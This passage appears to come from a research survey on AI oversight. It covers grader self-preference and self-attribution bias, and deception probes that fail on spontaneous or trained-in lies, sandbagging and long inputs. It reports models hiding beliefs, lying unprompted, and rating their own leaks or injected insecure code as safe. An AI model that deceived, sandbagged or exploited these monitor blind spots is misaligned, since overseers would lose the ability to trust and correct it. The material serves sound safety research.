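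Verification also produced larger gains on maths and logic than on questions of fact. A model can check a completed Sudoku row by row without being able to solve the puzzle, but it can't check a date without knowing it. If the generator got a fact wrong because its training data contained an error, a grader trained on similar data will probably have the same gap.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

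Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured shared errors more directly. Simply counting how often two models agree would not work, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, removes this part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On multiple-choice questions with n options, chance agreement is

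p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. Observed agreement is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Two models that choose different wrong options therefore count as disagreeing.

A κ of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. On questions with four options, two models that are each 70% accurate would agree 52% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 64% gives κ = 0.25. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 81% of the time by chance, so they would have to agree 86% of the time to have the same κ.

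Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The judges were prompted chat models and had no answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, using a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models similar to a capable judge also tend to be accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

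For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. If neither model did better without the options, Qwen2.5-72B must have accepted at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's.

This result is better evidence for shared errors than the comparison of solution texts, because CAPA compares models' choices between options, not their wording. But it is still a correlation, and models that choose the same wrong options may also write alike. Nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge while keeping its abilities fixed.

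Different mistakes also help when one model learns from another's labels. Goel and colleagues paired small models with larger ones in 12 combinations and trained the larger model on the smaller one's answers. The larger model improved most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes, though the correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement fell from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A developer who uses another model to label a grader's training examples may therefore gain more from one whose mistakes differ from the grader's.

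Choosing a grader from a different developer may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

More recent evidence, however, suggests that different models make mostly different grading errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the work of AI agents against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, was often too strict about code because it treated optional conditions as requirements.

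These findings may be compatible. The low overlap is between mistakes in grading, while CAPA measures mistakes in answering. The overlap is also not corrected for chance. If overlap means the errors both graders made as a share of the errors either made, two independent graders that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. Frontier graders may still share more errors than expected by chance, but they did not share most of their errors in these tasks, which is encouraging for using several graders together.

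### Familiar text

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to summarise news articles and then choose the better of two summaries, one of which was their own. All three favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, self-preference increased as recognition improved.

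Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, while accepting that a correlation could not prove it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation. They used public chatbot conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses, and defined

bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

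GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its response, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other response, a bias of 0.52. Its overall agreement with people was 88.0%, but it would have reached 87.6% by always choosing its own response, because people preferred that response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. The overall figure is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-4 can judge its own responses well.

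To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues looked at perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity responses, meaning text they found more predictable, more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, they favoured other models' responses about as often as their own. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. The researchers could not test this on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not access its probabilities. If this explanation is right, the bias extends to any model that writes like the judge, and an unrelated model could exploit it by imitating the judge's style.

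### How much self-preference is deserved

A model that writes better answers should prefer them, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On MATH-500, when the strongest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer, that answer was the right one 97% and 95% of the time, respectively.

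A judge can often be right to prefer its own answers without being able to recognize its errors. If its answer was right in 96% of the disputed pairs, a judge that always chose itself would be justified 96% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answers more often.

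Even these figures do not prove that the judge favours itself, because it may be unable to recognise the right answer to a question that it got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a simple substitution. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and kept the better answer the same. Self-preference is then

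excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
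| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. It disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. Self-preference remained in the larger Qwen2.5 models and in several models on MMLU, although the MATH-500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 examples.

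This result shows that most judges don't favor their own outputs, but it doesn't make them reliable. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary about half the time and another model's about two thirds of the time. In such cases the judge cannot tell which answer is better, and it will have the same difficulty with any generator. Substituting another model's answer for the judge's own also removes shared errors from the measure, and these are the errors a developer who wants to oversee another model should worry about. If the judge and the other model make the same error, the judge accepts both wrong answers equally, so its measured excess preference for its own answer is zero.

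Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges defended their wrong answers less often when they wrote a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. With the substitution in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and tended to increase the Qwen models' self-preference.

### The grader's own past act

Studies of self-preference compare different texts, so they can always confuse authorship with quality or style. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this by keeping the judged action the same and changing where it appeared. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three arrangements:

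- In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes a piece of code or takes an action and rates it in the same reply.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the baseline, the user presents the action in a new conversation.

One task was to fix real software issues, and each project's tests showed whether the fix worked. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same turn. (Another passage in the paper names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader for these figures.) The chance of ranking a failed fix above a working one therefore rose from about 1 in 100 in a new conversation to 11 in 100 in the same turn. Ratings of failed fixes rose more than ratings of working ones, so a stricter cut-off would not fully correct the problem.

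The effect also appeared in safety judgements. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve that code when it was presented as their own. In a simulation where an AI assistant leaked confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when it was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

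Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. When the code appeared in a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed it to the model, to another AI or to nobody. Panickssery and colleagues had found that swapping author labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of two sets of news articles but had no clear effect on the other. The bias depends on whether the action appears in the model's own part of the conversation, so a developer cannot rely on hiding the author's name to remove it or on adding the name to test for it.

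The bias is easy to miss in testing because developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code fixes, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the fixes appeared as Claude's own earlier replies. That test would not have revealed that the monitor works noticeably worse when Claude actually wrote the code. Such tests don't always miss the bias, however, since some risky computer actions written by others did receive lower risk ratings when they appeared as the model's own.

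More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, but starting a new conversation avoids it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends the same remedy for reviewing documents and code. The reviewer should see only the finished work and not be told who produced it. This takes more compute because the model must read the material again. Khullar and colleagues ran only short experiments, so the size of the effect in agent runs lasting several hours is unknown.

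### Correcting an error in one's own turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a similar swap to study correction instead of rating. The same error, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued, and the measure was

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

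A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its correction rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they missed, since they corrected them when a user made them.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data, because ordinary collections of example answers almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training data contains many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

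This seems to contradict the finding by Khullar and colleagues that the bias persists in reasoning models. But the tasks differ. Tsui did not ask the models to judge anything, so they may have failed because they tend to continue a reply once they have started it. Most of the errors were also planted, and Khullar and colleagues found the rating bias to be weak for planted material. A model that has learned to interrupt itself mid-reply could still rate the finished work too generously.

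Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a rough estimate of how much a new conversation helps on its own. A model misses most of the errors it leaves in its work even when they seem to come from someone else, either because it lacks the knowledge to spot them or because it still doesn't check.

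### When an unrelated model's outputs are easier to grade

A prompted grader can grade an unrelated model's outputs more accurately than its own if it knows enough to answer the questions and the other model makes different mistakes. Xiao and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B showed this pattern on exam questions. Conditions are best in maths and logic, where the grader can check steps that it would not have found itself. The advantage is even larger when compared with the grader rating its own work in the same conversation.

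A grader's advantage in checking another model's outputs rather than its own shrinks when the other model is much stronger, since its errors are harder for any grader to detect. The advantage also shrinks when the two models share a base model or gaps in knowledge. If neither model can answer a question, the grader is no more likely to catch an error in the other model's answer than in its own.

Training a grader on its own outputs counteracts this tendency. The maths grader in the worked example has a verifier gain of 21 points on its own answers and 11 on the other company's, which contain fewer of the slips it learned to catch. None of the studies of self-preference or self-attribution trained a grader this way, so the size of the effect on real models is unknown. Even an answer key teaches a grader little about mistakes it almost always accepts. Such a grader could therefore become very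 good at catching its own careless errors while still missing errors that come from its firm misconceptions, including when another model shares them.

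## Monitors trained on one model's behaviour

A company that trains a maths grader can collect plenty of wrong answers by giving its model hard problems. Lies and sabotage are much harder to collect, because a safety-trained model seldom produces them in ordinary use, and they may go unnoticed when it does. Developers therefore make their own examples by instructing a model to lie, writing lies for it, or taking them from another model. Real misbehaviour then comes from a different source than the monitor's training examples, even if the monitor only watches the model it was built for, and using it on a second model adds another difference.

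*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether it contains a knowing falsehood. About 76% come from existing datasets, with follow-up questions added. The rest include games in which models deceive each other, conversations in which a model is instructed or pressured to lie, and long transcripts of a disreputable assistant to which the model adds the last turn. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes and reports that they differ most in their training data, which ranged from 129,776 responses to just two, a yes and a no to the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

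Labels are also less certain than in maths. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a false statement is not enough to show that a model meant to deceive. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name that way. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be playing the part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, which would make its false statement sincere. A probe trained on such examples could learn to detect role-play, for example, instead of deception, and still score well on every test built the same way.

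### How a probe is built

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, the activation, for every token. The simplest probe turns one activation into a probability of misbehaviour:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, so that p is high on examples labelled as misbehaviour and low on the others. To judge a whole response, the developer averages the scores of its tokens or uses only the last token's score. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations.

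The weights only make sense for the model whose activations they were fitted to. There are two ways to use a probe's training data or the probe itself for a second model:

- Retrain it. The developer runs the labelled texts through the second model, records its activations and fits new weights. The probe then has access to the second model's internal state, but it may have learned from texts that this model would never write.
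- Use the first model as a reader. The second model's output goes through the first model, and the probe reads the first model's activations. This works even when the second model's weights are secret, but it costs an extra run, and the probe gets no information about the second model's internal state.

A monitor that reads another model's output can judge it only from the text and its own background knowledge. A retrained probe uses the model's internal activations, so it could in principle catch a lie that reads exactly like the truth.

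Papers on probes count a flag as a positive, so their "false positive" is a false alarm, a harmless output flagged by mistake. Other papers on graders use "false positive" for the opposite error, a false acceptance.

### One model reading another's text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested the second route on invented names, dates and citations. They had two Llama models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral Small 24B write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each of these items as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. They trained a probe for each model on that model's own answers, with small trainable additions to the model's layers that make the probe more accurate than the simple formula above. They then ran each probe on the answers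 of the other four models.

AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the model's own, so almost all of the skill transferred. This test seems to be missing for verifiers and critics. The training data could also come from another model. A probe on Mistral Small scored within 0.02 of its usual AUROC when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers instead of Mistral's.

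The remaining differences had more to do with model size than with whether the text came from the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, although they also had more trainable parameters. Every probe did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that large models produce true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned and so can't distinguish from fabricated ones. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that prompted verifiers had more trouble checking output from strong generators.

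Invented citations are a favourable case for transfer between models, because they are wrong whichever model wrote them. AUROC also does not show whether a cut-off chosen on one model's text would suit another's. Even on long answers from their own models, the best probes caught only about 70% of the fabrications at a 10% false alarm rate.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe on Google's Gemma 2 models could detect errors in text written by OpenAI models. In the news examples, a summary followed each article, and the OpenAI model had been prompted to add an unsupported detail to some of the summaries. The probe's F1 was 0.99 on one news collection and 0.97 on another. It was 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicts something earlier, such as a bald character going for a haircut. If half of the stories contained a contradiction,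 flagging all of them would score 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. With the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, the score was 0.84. The errors were produced deliberately, and within each collection the training and test sentences came from the same generator. The experiment shows that a probe can find errors in text its model did not write, but it doesn't test whether a probe trained on one generator's text works on another's.

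### Training on invented conversations

Synthetic data can work well when what the monitor must detect is present in the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's reply could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all of the training data. Its first examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write requests about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

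The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical notes and posts about mental health. Five of the datasets were natural text and one was synthetic. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, while using roughly a millionth of the compute.

The test was probably easier than real traffic, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations and the researchers dropped those it found ambiguous. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. Some telltale words had also survived the filtering. The probe flagged a user who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not after the word "emergency" was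 removed. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the collection under test improved the probes considerably.

### Longer inputs

A second model may also write far more than the one that supplied the training data, especially if it reasons at length or works as an agent. Google DeepMind had a similar problem with long user prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short prompts to train probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In one test, they placed attack requests before, after or inside large amounts of computer code. Harmless inputs built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

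| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token for each of 20 scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores +5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any input with an average score above zero. The attack alone averages +5. If 900,000 tokens of ordinary code follow it, the average falls to −0.999 and the input passes. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem to matter, but this was not enough at that length.

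The redesigned probe in the third row takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps only the highest average, so the surrounding code can't dilute the attack. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, though, because a longer text has more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. The probe in the fourth row caught every long attack but was useless, because it also flagged most of the harmless inputs. Training on long inputs solved the problem without a new design, but it took 22 times as much compute. Google applied these findings to the probes that now run on Gemini.

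### Borrowed lies

Deception is harder to detect because a lie and an honest answer can look alike. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared training data written by others with data written by the model itself. In each of the 65,000 examples in their main dataset, a user asks an AI system about something awkward it knows, and people or leading commercial models have written one truthful and one deceptive response. For a second version, the researchers had Llama write both responses, usually by instructing it to deceive, and kept the pairs that a judge model confirmed. They tried all four combinations of training and test sources on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

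Probes did worse when their training and test responses came from different sources. Those trained on borrowed responses and tested on Llama's own had the most false alarms. At 8B, with the cut-off set to catch nearly all the lies, they flagged more than half of the truthful responses. At 70B, probes trained on Llama's own responses and tested on borrowed ones did nearly as badly. Probes trained and tested on borrowed responses had the fewest false alarms, perhaps because those responses are short and clean. At 70B, probes trained and tested on Llama's own responses did about as well, as long as they had to catch no more than 90% of the lies.

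Probes did similarly badly when the subject matter changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to deceive, and applied them to the main dataset. On Llama 8B, a probe set to catch 99% of lies flagged about half of the truthful responses. On Qwen models, probes set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. For probes trained on the main dataset, that rate was below 3% in all but the smallest models.

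The difference between a 3% and a 30% false alarm rate determines whether the monitor is usable. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 responses are lies and the probe catches 90 of them. At a 3% false alarm rate, it also flags 297 truthful responses, so nearly one in four flags is correct. At 30%, it flags 2,970 truthful responses, so only one in 34 flags is correct.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Even when a probe is trained on a model's own lies, most of those lies were told on instruction. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test data, the 8B Llama model told 2,979 lies, only 271 of them without an instruction to deceive. The 70B model told 2,928 lies, 122 of them without such an instruction. Across all lies, AUROC was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. The researchers also measured, separately for each kind of lie, how often a deceptive response scored above the truthful response to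 the same question.

| Chance of scoring the lie higher | Probe trained on Llama's own responses | Probe trained on borrowed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous lies, 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Spontaneous lies, 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

For instructed lies, the same measure was between 0.90 and 1.00. At the cut-off used, the probes flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies at 8B and 2% at 70B. This poor performance barely affected the overall AUROC because spontaneous lies were so rare. At 70B, a probe that was perfect on instructed lies and performed at chance on the rest would still have an overall AUROC of 0.98.

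Training on the model's own responses helped, most clearly at 70B, but not enough to produce a reliable detector. The spontaneous lies were also subtle, and some barely count as lies. In one example, the "truthful" and "deceptive" responses both tell a religious leader, in nearly the same words, that explosives had passed through a checkpoint undetected, so no probe should be expected to separate them.

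*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better results with Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. This test did not pair each lie with a truthful answer to the same question, so the probes may have scored higher partly by recognising scenarios in which the model tends to lie. Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to name the type of lie. After training on instructed lies, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that spontaneous lies leave fainter traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect instructed ones too. That would make a small set of spontaneous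 lies more useful for training than a large set of instructed ones, but the result comes from one model and scenarios written by GPT-5 mini.

Lies that a model has learned in training are even further from the behaviour these monitors were trained on. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 versions that hide something. One version assumes that every user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies having any view of the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning mentions the belief, so the model does seem to believe the opposite of what it says, which answers part of Smith and colleagues' objection.

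Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of a model's yes-or-no answers. On lies told on instruction, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85 for the unmodified Qwen models. On the models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. The best of the three was a probe trained on transcripts in which someone asks the model afterwards whether it lied. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs.

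This failure came from a change in how the lying arose, not from the move to a new model family. The same methods had worked across 31 open models when the models were told to lie, and had worked better on more capable ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in earlier work, where detectors often failed on new types of lie, particularly when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone.

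A small study of honesty training suggests that a model's own misbehaviour is not always the best training data. In a forum post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe training GPT-4.1 to admit to wrong answers, using either its own mistakes or answers it never gives. Training on answers it never gives made the model much more likely to admit to a hidden goal in a later, quite different task than training on its own mistakes did. But it also did more harm, because the model then got wrong 48% of a set of factual questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 11% after training on its own mistakes. The authors tested one model, mostly with a single training run per version, and studied what a model reports about itself, so the result is only weak evidence about monitors.

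### Keeping the directions that transfer

When a probe fails on new data, the information it needs may still be in the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with examples of role-played deception and tested it on other kinds. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. A probe trained on sandbagging examples with only these components reached 0.869, so the role-play probe had the right information available but had learned to rely on other information.

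Yoo and Skapars next looked for components that would transfer. They used labelled examples of the new kind of deception to choose the components, but still fitted the weights on role-play alone. Around 14 or 15 components were enough to raise AUROC to 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. This shows that transfer is possible, but a developer who had those labels could train on them directly.

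The more useful version needs no labels from the new setting. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples at either end, described the difference between them, and rated how likely that difference was to hold elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 components with the top rating reached 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to 0.929. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily tended to capture surface features of the role-play scenarios, while those that transferred captured the contrast between honesty and deception more generally.

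The method has been tried on only one model and one training set, and it helped least with sandbagging, the kind of deception least like the training examples. It also changes the scenario but not the model that generates the text. A developer could apply it to a second model by collecting that model's activations on the same role-play texts, but would still need examples of the second model actually lying to check whether it worked.

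## How graders do on human work

Most of the graders so far judged work by models, and their verdicts could be checked against a test or an answer key. But a program that a model writes may pass its tests and still be of little use to the person who asked for it. Work written by people may also read unlike anything in the grader's training. A grader that handles one of these situations may fail in the other.

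### Model work done for people

A developer who uses a coding agent asks for a change, corrects the agent, edits its code and decides what to keep. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic on records of such work from OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. They split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finishes. Few segments came with any evidence of success, and the researchers used two kinds:

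- Merge: the project accepted the pull request (a proposed change to its code) that the segment contributed to. This label exists for 6% of segments. Every segment behind a pull request gets the same label, even if the user later rewrote that part.
- Code survival: the share of the lines written in the segment that remain in the final merged change. This label exists for 4% of segments.

Both labels depend on people noticing what is wrong with the code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that agents' pull requests contained more redundant code than human developers', yet reviewers responded to them with more neutral or positive emotion. People can therefore leave poor code in place because it looks plausible.

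To train on the unlabelled segments, Wang, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 mark each one for 24 features of behaviour. Thirteen are faults of the agent, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or leaving the work incomplete. Nine describe the user's next message, including its tone and whether the user asks the agent to undo something, and two cover technical failures. o3 had no information on whether the code was merged or survived. They then trained the critic, a version of Qwen3-4B, to predict both the features and the outcome from the record of the run.

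For comparison, the researchers trained a critic only on 4,238 benchmark runs from SWE-Gym. On real use, its AUROC was 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for code survival, slightly worse than guessing. They conclude that passing unit tests is a poor guide to what users keep, which may be true, but this critic also did badly on benchmarks. Its picks from eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task solved 45.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.9% for random picks. Shum and colleagues had seen similar trouble in graders trained on fewer than 5,000 runs, so the small training set may explain part of the failure.

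Training on real use helped a little. Critics trained only to predict the outcome scored 0.64 for merges and 0.65 for survival. Adding the 24 features lowered the score for merges to 0.58. It raised the score for survival to 0.69 when success required all of a segment's code to survive, but lowered it to 0.54 when half was enough.

### From one underlying model to another

The features made more difference when the critic judged agents running on different models. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran OpenHands on each SWE-bench Verified task four times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four times with Claude Opus 4.5, and the critics picked one attempt per task. The table shows the percentage-point change in tasks solved compared with a random pick. It covers only tasks with at least one success and one failure, since the choice makes no difference on the others.

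| Critic's training | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real use, outcome only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real use, features, all code survives | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Real use, features, at least half survives | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Real use, features, exact share predicted | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The outcome-only critic was the best of the five on Sonnet's runs but worse than chance on Opus's. Wang, Chen and colleagues call this overfitting to one underlying model. Both models come from Anthropic and ran in the same software, so switching models within one family was enough to make the critic harmful.

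Adding the features turned the loss on Opus into a small gain but lowered the result on Sonnet by 3.1 points. Only one of the three versions with features clearly gained on both models. Its 2.6-point gain on Opus amounts to at most four tasks, because the combined set had 148. The fix is promising, but the evidence for it comes from few tasks, and it does not extend to a model from another developer.

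The last column is harder to interpret because a critic choosing from both models' attempts can gain just by preferring the stronger model. The critic that predicted the exact share of surviving code gained slightly on each model alone but lost 12.3 points on the two together, most likely because it favoured the weaker model's runs. The best critic's 15.9-point gain probably comes partly from favouring the stronger model's runs. The separate columns are a better guide for a developer choosing among one new agent's attempts.

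The researchers also used the critic to save computation. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 beat a random choice by 17.7 points and took 1.35 attempts on average. The outcome-only critic gained 19.1 points with 1.76 attempts, so the features were not essential for this use. When the researchers fine-tuned a coding model on the segments that the critic ranked highest, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks. Fine-tuning on an equal number of segments whose code had survived raised the score to 50.4%.

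### The same content in human and model words

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent wrote and an AI product reviewed. They had no matching set of human-written pull requests, so their data cannot show whether AI reviewers treat people's code differently. A study of that question has to compare human and AI code of equal quality or have people judge the same work.

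In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. For products, the models worked from a list of facts drawn from the human description. For papers, they had the full text and a target length. For films, they had only the title and year, so the content of the two summaries could differ. The same models then saw each pair of human and model texts in both orders and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. As a control, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what.

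| Model-written text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so a model that chooses them is not necessarily biased. The gap between the two columns is a better estimate of bias, and it ranges from 53 points for GPT-4's product descriptions to zero for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, adds that the texts did not name their author, so the models may not have been responding to AI authorship itself.

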